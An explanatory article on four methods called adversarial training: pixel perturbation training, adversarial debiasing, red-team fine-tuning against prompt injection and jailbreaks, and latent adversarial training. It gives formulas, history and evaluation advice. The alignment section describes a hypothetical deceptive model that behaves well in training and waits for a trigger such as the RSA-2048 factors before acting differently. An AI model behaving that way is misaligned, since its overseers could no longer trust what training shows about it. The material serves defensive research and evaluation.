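# Adversarial training in robustness, fairness and alignment research: four methods under one name

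## Background: training a model against an adversary

Adversarial training means training a machine-learning model against an opponent that looks for its failures. Researchers use the term for methods of making image classifiers resistant to tampering, keeping information about sex or race out of a model's predictions, and reducing harmful behavior in language models. The opponent may be a short calculation, a second neural network or a group of people.

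### Models, losses and the worst case

A model here is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a label such as "7" or "dog", while a language model takes in text and returns more text. To train a model, developers choose a loss, a formula that gives a high number when the output is far from the desired one. They then compute the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which small changes to the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and move the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. This move is called a gradient step, and training repeats it many times, each time on a small batch of examples.

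Ordinary training aims at a low loss on average, and an average can be low while the model fails badly on inputs that are rare in the data or missing from it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore replaced the ordinary loss on each example with the worst loss that an adversary could cause there:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i)$$

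θ stands for the parameters, n for the number of training examples, xᵢ for the i-th input, yᵢ for its correct label, and L for the loss. The maximization is the inner problem, which is to find, for each example, the change δ that raises the loss most, out of a set 𝒮 of permitted changes. Solving it amounts to attacking the model. The minimization is the outer problem, which is to find parameters that keep the loss low even after the attack. In practice, training alternates between the two. The adversary searches for changes while the parameters are held fixed, the model takes a gradient step on the changed examples, and the adversary searches again because the updated model has different weak points.

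This version covers changes to inputs, but the inner search in a min-max problem can also range over the weights of a second network, whole prompts, or the numbers inside the model. With neural networks, neither the inner maximization nor the outer minimization is guaranteed to reach a global solution. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that when two networks compete, the objective is nonconvex for one and nonconcave for the other, so the classical conditions for reaching a global solution do not hold. A low loss at the end of training may therefore mean that the model is robust, or only that the inner search was weak.

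### The four methods

In *perturbation training*, the adversary changes each training input, within a fixed limit, to raise the loss as much as possible, and the model learns to give the original label anyway. The aim is a classifier that stays accurate under small, deliberate changes to its input.

*Adversarial debiasing* trains a predictor against a second model, which learns to predict a protected attribute (a characteristic such as sex or race on which decisions should not depend) from the predictor's outputs or internal representation. Training penalizes the predictor when the second model can recover the attribute.

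In *red-team fine-tuning*, people or programs look for prompts that make a language model misbehave. Developers then train the model further on those prompts.

*Latent adversarial training* (LAT) trains a model to behave well while an optimizer disturbs its activations. Activations are the numbers that the model's layers compute between input and output.

### Threat model, guarantee and generalization

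A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and may change. One attacker might want a classifier to misread a road sign, have a copy of the network, and be able to change every pixel by at most one part in a hundred. Another might only be able to submit photographs and see the resulting labels. The perturbation set 𝒮 in the formula specifies only what the adversary may change during training. If 𝒮 contains only small pixel changes, it excludes rotated photographs, so training does not require the model to handle rotation. Adversarial debiasing fits this vocabulary less well because it need not involve an attacker. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) use how well the adversary predicts the attribute as a measure of how much the representation depends on it.

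A guarantee is a statement proved to hold for every case in a defined set, unlike a measured success rate. As Mądry and colleagues point out, the min-max form gives a guarantee if the worst loss over 𝒮 is small enough, because then no change in 𝒮 can fool the model. But an attack algorithm finds only the worst loss it can reach, which may be lower than the true worst loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the losses it found clustered tightly. This is good evidence that other gradient-based searches would do little better, but they present that as a conjecture and acknowledge that isolated, much worse points may exist.

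Generalization means that what a model learned in training holds beyond the training conditions. The word has three senses here, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others:

- **To new examples.** A model trained on attacked images of handwritten digits also resists the same attack on digits it has never seen.
- **To new kinds of attack.** The model also resists attacks that its training did not include. Adding adversarial examples to the training data gives no guarantee of this, as the survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) notes.
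- **To new populations or settings.** The model keeps its properties when the data come from somewhere else. A classifier of opinions trained on film reviews may have to judge book reviews, and a lending model fitted in one region may move to another.

A developer who tests on fresh images, with the attack used in training, has examined the first sense only.

### Adversarial examples and the first use of the phrase

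Researchers were studying how to fool classifiers before the term "adversarial examples" existed. Goodfellow (2017), in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy*, starts his timeline with a 2004 paper on fooling spam filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label, and for every network they studied, they found changes that a person could hardly see. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including ones trained on different data.

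They also put the altered examples back into training. A small digit classifier trained on a constantly refreshed pool of them reached a test error below 1.2%, against 1.6% with a standard penalty on large weights and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The gain appeared only when they generated adversarial examples for the outputs of each layer and used them to train the layers above. Examples for the higher layers seemed the most useful. This method resembles LAT, which came about a decade later, although its purpose was better accuracy on ordinary digits.

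The search was too slow for routine use. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced it with a single gradient calculation, and they called training on the results "adversarial training". It reduced their network's error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. They described the procedure as minimizing the worst-case error under an adversary's changes, and said it could also be seen as learning to play a game. Mądry and colleagues later formalized the worst-case interpretation and connected it to robust optimization, a field whose formulations they trace to the statistician Abraham Wald.

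### Competing networks and the route to fairness

Six months earlier, Ian Goodfellow had been first author of another paper with "adversarial" in its title. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks at once. A generator G turns random noise z into artificial data, such as images, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that a given item is real. The paper compares them to counterfeiters and police. Their contest is also a min-max problem:

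$$\min_{G}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The discriminator raises this value by distinguishing real items from generated ones, and the generator lowers it by producing items that pass as real. For any fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_g is the distribution of generated items. Substituting this output into the formula gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. The ideal game therefore has one solution, in which the generator reproduces the data distribution and the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every item.

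The proof that training reaches this point assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that is optimal at every step. Real systems adjust the weights of finite networks, and Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) states that the results, which depend on convexity, do not apply to them. A generator that trains too far ahead of its discriminator can also collapse, turning many noise inputs into the same output.

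The adversary in this procedure is a second network that learns alongside the first and is useful for the training signal it supplies. The procedure involves no attack on inputs. Edwards and Storkey trace the idea to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991, in which predictors pushed the parts of a representation to become independent of one another.

Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky's *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (September 2014) described a related method. In domain adaptation, a model trains on labeled data from one source and then works on unlabeled data from another. Their network computes features of the input and passes them to both a label predictor and a domain classifier, which guesses the input's source. A gradient reversal layer sits between the features and the domain classifier. It passes values forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by a negative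 number on the backward pass. The same backward pass therefore improves the domain classifier and changes the features to make its task harder.

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, call generative adversarial networks a related idea but derive their own method, gradient reversal, from a theorem. The theorem bounds a classifier's error on a new data source by the sum of its error on the old source, a measure of how well any classifier of the same class can tell the two sources apart, and terms for sample size and for whether a single classifier could do well on both.

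Edwards and Storkey, who name domain-adversarial learning as their inspiration, apply it to fairness by treating the values of a sensitive attribute as domains. The adversary tries to tell women's records from men's instead of film reviews from book reviews. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) reviews earlier work under the heading "Adversarial training". That section credits the generative networks paper with pioneering the technique and does not mention altered inputs. The phrase had come to refer to two lines of research, with one researcher prominent in both. *Adversarial Training* (Burst, 2019), a blog post on language processing, warns readers not to confuse the two, but also describes hybrids in which a second network learns to produce the adversarial examples.

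### From altered pixels to language and alignment

Inputs had to be altered differently in language because a word, unlike a pixel, can't change by a hundredth. Burst describes some researchers who therefore perturbed embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network, but the result no longer corresponded to any real text. Others inserted distracting sentences, swapped in synonyms or paraphrased. Those attacks produce readable text, but a person may have to judge whether the meaning has been preserved, so the perturbation set no longer has a precise boundary.

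Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, adopted the phrase for another purpose, preventing rare catastrophic acts. In the podcast interview AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler, who worked on an adversarial training project at Redwood Research, credits Paul Christiano with dividing alignment into two parts. The first is judging a system's actions well enough to train it, and the second is keeping it from ever causing a catastrophe. Christiano proposed adversarial training for the second part. An adversary would look for inputs on which a model behaves unacceptably, and training would penalize the model for that behavior. Honest mistakes count as acceptable, so the model would not have to perform well on every input.

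Evan Hubinger developed the proposal in a 2019 post, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. He first explains why good behavior in training is limited evidence of good behavior in deployment. If a model behaves acceptably in n training steps, deployment exactly resembles training, and every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, then the chance of at least one unacceptable act in m deployment steps is m/(n + m + 1). After a million acceptable training steps, the risk is about 0.1% over a thousand deployment steps and about 50% over a million. The calculation fails if deployment differs from training, and a model that searches for such a difference could exploit it.

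Hubinger takes from Christiano the example of RSA-2048, a very large number whose two prime factors nobody has published. A deceptive model could behave well until the factors appear in its input. No adversary can produce that input during training, because it would have to factor the number, but the factors may well become public once the model is in use. The proposed remedy is to relax the adversary's task so that it only has to describe such a situation, in what Christiano calls a pseudo-input. Overseers would then have to estimate how the model would act in circumstances they cannot produce, which Hubinger regards as hard. By 2022 alignment writers had suggested LAT as a more practical relaxation, in which an adversary with access to the activations might create the internal state that the factors would trigger, without finding the factors.

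The original difficulty remains for adversaries that need a concrete input. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes adversarial training as the most common way to reduce risk in today's AI systems. It calls deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can act differently later, an especially dangerous case where the method might fail. The paper discusses ways to estimate the probability of a disaster without first finding an input that causes one.

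## Finding out which method a claim refers to

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) announced an update to the company's web browser, whose built-in AI agent can click and type for the user. The update included "a newly adversarially trained model", a phrase that the news site CyberScoop repeated. The method was red-team fine-tuning, but this becomes clear only further down the announcement. OpenAI had built a language model that searches for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads, and trained the agent on them, prioritizing those that still worked.

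Published definitions differ, so they would not have settled the matter. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), which reports the Redwood Research project, uses the term for finding inputs on which a model does especially badly and then training it on them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it more narrowly as adding adversarial examples to the training data with their correct labels, and generating them repeatedly during training. Training a chatbot once on a stored file of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse) fits the Redwood definition but not NIST's. Adversarial debiasing fits neither, because its adversary doesn't look for inputs.

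### Five questions

It is more useful to ask about the procedure itself:

1. What does the adversary change?
2. Within what limit?
3. Does the adversary adapt to the current model during training, or is its data fixed?
4. What is the model rewarded for?
5. What follows if training succeeds?

The kind of system alone doesn't show what the adversary changes. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), the adversarially trained models are copies of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. A ten-step gradient search attacked them by shifting their word embeddings, and nobody wrote attack prompts. Sometimes the adversary changes something that none of the four methods covers. In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), it changes the model's weights, imitating someone who downloads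 a model and retrains it to be harmful.

A limit can be checked only if it comes with a number and a unit. In the GPT-2 experiment, the search could move each embedding by at most 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average embedding's length, depending on the run. The contractors who attacked Redwood's classifier, which was meant to detect descriptions of injuries, had no such limit. They could write any passage and submit it if the classifier's injury score fell below 0.05 and they believed the passage described an injury.

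A fixed set of attacks will miss any weak points that an update creates, so it matters whether the adversary adapts. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) contrasts the two approaches for training language models to correct themselves after they begin a harmful answer. Earlier work trained on fixed harmful openings, whereas the new method uses openings that the current model produces under attack. Many procedures fall between the two. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their classifier several times and collected new examples against each updated version. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a language model that learned to attack a group of defender models while they learned to resist it. OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6, so its weights did not adapt to that model.

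The reward matters because a chatbot rewarded only for refusing attacks could learn to refuse everything. OpenAI rewarded the defender models for resisting GPT-Red and for completing their original tasks, and it tested GPT-5.6 for excessive refusals. Google DeepMind's security team, quoted by IT Brief New Zealand, likewise trained its Gemini model to ignore injected instructions and carry out the user's request. The team described the training data as "a large dataset of realistic scenarios", which does not make clear whether the team generated new attacks as Gemini changed.

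The last question is what success would mean, which is separate from whether a particular training run succeeded. The table gives the usual answers for each method.

| Question | Perturbation training | Adversarial debiasing | Red-team fine-tuning | Latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the adversary change? | The input, such as pixel values | Nothing but its own guess at the protected attribute | The prompt, or other text that the model reads | The activations in one or more layers |
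| Within what limit? | A stated maximum change to each input | No limit applies to changes; the adversary's design and the information it receives limit what it can detect | No formal limit; the red team's instructions, access and time set practical ones | A stated maximum disturbance, often one for each layer |
| Does it adapt to the current model? | Yes, typically at every training step | Yes, it learns alongside the predictor | It varies, from a fixed set of prompts to repeated new rounds | Yes, the optimizer searches again as the model changes |
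| What is the model rewarded for? | Giving the original label | Predicting well while the adversary guesses badly | Refusing, or doing the user's task despite the attack | Giving the desired output despite the disturbance |
| What follows if training succeeds? | No permitted change to the examples covered causes an error | The adversary can't use the predictions to improve its guess | The model behaves better on the kinds of prompts that the red team found | The model behaves well under the permitted disturbances; its response to real attacks needs a separate test |

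### What each adversary represents

The debiasing adversary is a measuring device and does not represent an attacker. The one Zhang and colleagues built receives the predictor's output and, for some definitions of fairness, the true outcome. It can't alter a loan application or mislead the lender.

In this setting, a weak adversary is a poor test of whether the prediction depends on the attribute. Zhang and colleagues show that if the adversary can detect only linear relationships, successful training rules out only linear relationships between the two, and a more complicated dependence could remain. A good result also does not show that the model resists fraud, because an applicant who invents an income is attacking the input, and training did not include such attacks.

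Red-team fine-tuning assumes an attacker, but nobody can list everything the attacker might try. One can check whether an altered image belongs to a perturbation set by subtracting the original and comparing the difference with the limit, but no such calculation shows whether a paragraph is a permitted attack. OpenAI describes the places where its browser agent may encounter hostile text as "effectively unbounded", and acknowledges that this kind of attack makes deterministic guarantees difficult. In the scenarios used to train GPT-Red, the attacker may control only an email body, a webpage banner or part of a file, but the scenarios don't restrict what it writes there.

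Redwood's project had a further difficulty because Ziegler and colleagues had deliberately chosen a definition of failure that could not be stated formally. They relied on human judges to decide which passages described an injury, so they could not have proved a guarantee even with a complete list of possible passages.

In LAT the adversary can change the model's activations, while a person attacking a chatbot can only supply input. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) want the model to withstand failures that its developers have not found. They state that they are not trying to defend against an attacker with access to the activations.

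This does not make the LAT adversary stronger than a real attacker in every respect. Casper and colleagues point out that some internal states cannot arise from any real input, so part of the training may deal with situations that never occur. Real inputs may also produce states that the adversary cannot reach, because the size limit keeps it close to the activations that a training prompt produces, and an unusual prompt may produce activations much further away. A model that resists the training adversary may therefore still fail against people who write prompts, so the benefit has to be measured.

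### Reading the same claim about four systems

Suppose an organization is considering a road-sign classifier, a credit model, a chatbot and an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Each model's description includes the sentence "the model was adversarially trained".

For the road-sign classifier, "adversarial training" most likely means perturbation training. The buyer can conclude that the developer trained on deliberately altered images, but not how large the alterations were or how often the finished classifier still fails. The buyer also cannot conclude that the classifier comes with a proof. NIST lists adversarial training separately from randomized smoothing and formal verification, two methods that can certify some of a classifier's predictions.

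Above all, the buyer can't conclude that the classifier can handle a vandalized sign. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists attacks on sign recognition that use stickers, projected light, lasers and shadows. A typical perturbation set allows only a small change to each pixel, so it doesn't cover a sticker, which changes a few pixels a lot. The document to request is the robustness evaluation, including the perturbation set, the attack used and the robust accuracy (the share of test inputs still classified correctly under that attack).

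After that, the buyer should ask for a physical test. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes one in which researchers printed original and altered signs and photographed them at various distances and angles. They first confirmed that all four classifiers recognized the unaltered signs in the same conditions, so they would not mistake ordinary errors for successful attacks. Their signs were on A4 paper, much smaller than real ones, so a buyer would do better to ask for full-size signs at driving distances.

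The sentence is more ambiguous for a credit model because it could mean either debiasing or training against applicants who adjust their answers to get a loan. If the developer confirms that it means debiasing, the buyer may conclude that training penalized the model when a second model could infer some protected attribute. The buyer still does not know which attribute that was or which definition of fairness the developer chose.

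A model can satisfy one definition of fairness and violate another. Suppose that 80% of applicants in one group would repay a loan and 60% in another. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would make no errors in either group, so it would satisfy equality of odds (equal error rates between groups). But it would approve 80% of one group and 60% of the other, which violates demographic parity (equal approval rates). Zhang and colleagues note that the two aims generally conflict. The buyer should ask which definition was used and request a table of approval and error rates by group, calculated on recent applicants from the lender's own market. Another useful test is a probe, a new classifier trained to predict an applicant's group from the model's outputs or internal representation.

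With a chatbot, the sentence probably refers to red-team fine-tuning, although it might refer to shifted embeddings, as in the GPT-2 experiment. If it means red-teaming, the buyer may conclude that the developer found some failures and trained against them, but not that the chatbot resists other kinds of attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) observes that many methods for language models address a single attack setting, and that researchers rarely test whether the protection transfers. For example, training against prompt injections hidden in web pages is poor evidence that a chatbot resists jailbreaks typed by its users.

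The buyer should ask for the system card, a developer's report on a model's training and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has separate sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection, so a reader can at least see which threat each result concerns. The buyer should also find out whether the developer replayed old attacks or searched for new ones. OpenAI reports doing both for its later model GPT-6 Astra, using jailbreaks from earlier testing periods as regression tests and running new rounds of automated red-teaming. Replaying old attacks can show that earlier repairs still work, but only a new search can reveal failures the developer didn't already know about. Either result should come with a count of the harmless requests that the chatbot refuses.

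An open-weight model may have gone through any of these procedures, and LAT is a realistic possibility. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, released models trained with disturbances at four layers, each with its own limit. Their adversary pushed the models toward harmful answers while they trained the models to refuse. They also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve general performance. They found the resulting Llama 3 models relatively hard to jailbreak, but still discovered prompts that worked. If the developer confirms that it used LAT, the buyer can conclude that the model was trained to behave well under internal disturbance, but not that it refuses every harmful request, even if nobody alters the weights.

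Anyone who downloads the model can retrain it, so somebody may well alter its weights. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* cites earlier work in which ten harmful question-and-answer pairs were enough to make a model produce harmful responses. So after reading the model card, the usual documentation for a released model, the buyer should ask for a test in which the evaluators retrain all the weights on harmful data and then measure the attack success rate.

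The test should use more than one harmful dataset. The same paper compares its defense, PATCHER, with ordinary safety fine-tuning. After both models were retrained on one dataset, harmful requests succeeded 18.2% of the time against PATCHER and 56.0% against the ordinary model. When they were retrained on another, the same requests succeeded 71.4% and 76.1% of the time. If a developer reported only the results from the first dataset, a buyer would have little warning of how often harmful requests succeed after retraining on the other.

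## Training a classifier against small changes to its input

Perturbation training requires a precise definition of a small change. An image reaches a classifier as a list of numbers, one for each color channel of each pixel. The developer chooses a norm, which measures the size of a change to that list, and a limit on that size, ε. Under the maximum norm (ℓ∞), the adversary may change every number by up to ε. Under the Euclidean norm (ℓ₂), the limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others.

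Most of the results below concern CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, and the usual limit ε is 8/255 in the maximum norm, which lets each number change by up to 8. A larger ε covers more attacks, but the altered image must still fit its original label. Mądry and colleagues point out that if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε exceeds 0.5, an adversary can turn any image uniformly gray, which would fool any classifier.

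### Finding the perturbation

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the single gradient calculation that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, finds a perturbation in one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The sign of the loss gradient with respect to the input, rather than the weights, shows whether raising each number in the image would raise or lower the loss. FGSM moves every number by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and thousands of tiny changes add up. Random noise does much less harm because its effects mostly cancel out. Training on noise is also a poor substitute for training on FGSM images. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on two kinds of random noise, the classifiers still got 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM images wrong, about as many as a classifier trained without noise.

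FGSM relies on the gradient at the original image, but in a neural network the gradient changes as the image does. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves the result back to the nearest permitted point. Under the maximum norm, Π clips each number to within ε of its original value, while under the Euclidean norm it shrinks any change longer than ε to length ε.

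One round of training then goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of labeled images and hold the weights fixed.
2. Move each image to a random point within the limit.
3. Apply the PGD update a set number of times, also keeping pixel values in their valid range.
4. Calculate the loss on the altered images with their original labels, and take a gradient step on the weights.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 with a limit of 8. The seven steps and the weight update each need a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training takes about eight times the usual computation. They saw no benefit in restarting the search several times per batch, because each image gets a new random start each time it comes up.

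### Why the gradient at the worst case is the one to follow

The weight update treats the perturbation as fixed, although the adversary will respond to the new weights. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization from the 1960s, explains why this can work. Let g(θ, δ) be the loss on an image with perturbation δ, and let φ(θ) be its maximum over all permitted δ. If a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, and g is smooth enough in θ, then

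$$\nabla\varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta^*)$$

A small change in the weights affects the worst-case loss by changing the loss at δ* and possibly by shifting the worst perturbation slightly. Because δ* already maximizes the loss, the effect of that shift is negligible for a small enough step. The developer can therefore treat δ* as fixed and calculate an ordinary gradient on the altered image.

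Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply because PGD solves the inner problem only approximately. A more serious problem arises when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues had stated as a corollary that the gradient at any worst-case perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved this with a counterexample.

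Their co-author Volkan Cevher gives a simple version in a lecture, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Suppose the loss is θδ and the adversary may choose any δ between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is then |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ gives the same loss, so the search may return δ = 1. The gradient with respect to θ is then 1, so the update moves θ below zero, which raises |θ| whatever the step size.

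Such ties may matter in practice, since Cevher also shows that searches from different starting points typically end at clearly different perturbations. Latorre and colleagues proposed an update that accounts for this, and it raised robustness faster early in training on CIFAR-10. But in networks with the standard ReLU units and batch normalization, ordinary PGD training still gave better results, which they acknowledge current theory can't explain. The case for following the PGD gradient therefore rests partly on experiments. Mądry and colleagues observed that following it steadily reduced the loss on attacked training images.

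### A linear classifier, where the answer is exact

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. With a label y of +1 or −1, its margin is y(w·x), which is positive when the answer is correct. Under the maximum norm, the adversary does most damage by moving every input by ε against the sign of its weight, or with it if the label is −1. The inner problem therefore has an exact solution:

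$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\,w\cdot(x+\delta) = y\,w\cdot x - \varepsilon\sum_j |w_j|$$

A linear classifier with weights (3, −2, 1) gives the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.1), labelled +1, a margin of 1.5 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.2. If each coordinate can change by up to ε, the margin can fall by up to 6ε, because the absolute weights add up to 6. At ε = 0.1, the worst input is (0.4, 0.3, 0.0), which has a margin of 0.6. At ε = 0.25, the worst input has a margin of −0.3, so the classifier gets it wrong, as it does for the worst input at any ε above 0.2.

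Under a Euclidean limit, the length of the weight vector, √14 or about 3.74, replaces the sum of absolute weights. A limit of 0.25 then reduces the margin by about 0.94, which leaves it positive at about 0.26. The same ε reduces the margin less here because the adversary can't move all three inputs by 0.25 at once, so a value of ε means little unless the norm is also given.

To train this classifier, a developer can put the reduced margin into the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)). At ε = 0.1, one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 changes the weights to about (3.14, −1.89, 1.00) and raises the worst-case margin from 0.60 to 0.69. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this method with a standard penalty on the sum of absolute weights. Unlike that penalty, the reduction is inside the loss, so its effect fades once the classifier is right by a wide margin.

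In this linear case, FGSM finds the true worst perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits attacked at ε = 0.25. The sum of absolute weights usually grows with the number of inputs, so a change too small to notice in any one pixel does more damage.

### Overfitting to the training attack

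Neural networks can learn to defeat FGSM without becoming robust. Mądry and colleagues trained the same large network in three ways and measured its accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255:

| Training | Ordinary images | FGSM attack | 20-step PGD attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

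The FGSM-trained network did better on attacked images than on ordinary ones. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces such a restricted set of examples that a network can learn to recognize them. A developer who tested the network only with FGSM would have reported 95.1% robust accuracy, even though a stronger attack could fool it every time. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested with the training attack, so the improvement they measured on attacked digits may not hold against a stronger one.

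This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, depends heavily on ε. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each model. Networks trained with FGSM kept 61.58% accuracy at 4/255 but 0.00% at 8/255, where their accuracy on ordinary images was 84.89%. Better single-step methods stay robust at larger ε. One that starts from a random point kept 35.77% at 8/255 but collapsed at 10/255. The paper's method kept 42.43% at 8/255 and 25.89% at 10/255. Single-step training saves much computation, but the developer has to check the trained network with a multi-step attack at the intended ε.

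Training on PGD examples has another problem, called robust overfitting. *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* (Zhang, Backes and Zhang, 2023) describes how robust accuracy on test images jumps when the developer first reduces the size of the weight updates, then declines as training continues. The model keeps improving on attacked versions of its training images, but no longer improves on attacked versions of new images. The usual remedy is to attack a separate set of images during training and keep the version of the model that does best on them.

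Cevher suggests that part of the trouble comes from what the adversary maximizes. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Suppose one perturbation leaves the correct label with a probability of 0.30 and divides the rest evenly among nine others. The model still answers correctly, with a loss of 1.20. Another perturbation leaves the correct label with 0.45 and gives 0.55 to a single wrong label, so the model answers incorrectly even though the loss is only 0.80. An adversary that maximizes cross-entropy would choose the first perturbation and miss the error. Cevher and his colleagues instead had the adversary maximize the amount by which a wrong label's score exceeds the correct one's, and they saw no robust overfitting in their experiments.

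### Accuracy on ordinary images

In the table above, PGD training cost the network 7.9 percentage points on ordinary images. TRADES, a 2019 method, makes the balance adjustable. It minimizes

$$L\big(f(x),y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

where f(x) is the model's list of label probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two such lists are identical. The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary images. The second penalizes the largest change in the prediction that the adversary can cause, whether or not the original prediction was right. Raising β puts more weight on stability.

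TRADES was a clear advance when it appeared. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests submitted models with AutoAttack, lists the TRADES model at 84.92% accuracy on ordinary images and 53.08% under attack. It lists a model of the same architecture from Mądry and colleagues at 87.14% on ordinary images and 44.04% under attack.

Giving stability more weight does not always make a model more robust, however. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) tried five values of β on one model. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 95.21% to 93.07% and robust accuracy from 71.22% to 70.69%. Robust accuracy was highest, at 71.31%, when β was 3, whereas earlier researchers had found 5 best for a different architecture. A developer should therefore tune β again for each new model.

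Papers on robust models often leave out the accuracy of a comparable model with ordinary training, so readers can't see how much accuracy was lost. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench, using ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 3.5 points for a Euclidean limit of 0.5 and 7.6 points for the usual maximum-norm limit. The average difference was 8.5 points on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

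About half of these comparisons used a related architecture because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average losses ranged from 4.0 to 14.0 points. Even these figures do not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because many robust models also trained on data that the ordinary models did not have, which probably made the loss look smaller than it was. The figures are also averages over all images, and the loss can differ between classes.

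### Data, computation and the current leaders

Robust classification needs a larger model than ordinary classification because the boundary between two classes must stay clear of a whole region around each image, which usually makes the boundary more complicated. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some gave every image the same label, although ordinary training had produced an accurate classifier of the same size.

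Adversarial training also needs more data. Wu and colleagues used 50 million synthetic images from a diffusion model alongside the 50,000 real training images. With real images alone, their model reached 77.16% accuracy on ordinary images and 56.85% under a 40-step PGD attack. When 90% of the training mixture was synthetic, it reached 94.40% and 73.77%. They used a vision transformer, an architecture they say needs a particularly large amount of data, so other models may gain less.

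*Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2023) shows that, for some visible perturbations, adversarial training on a small dataset can give lower robust accuracy than ordinary training.

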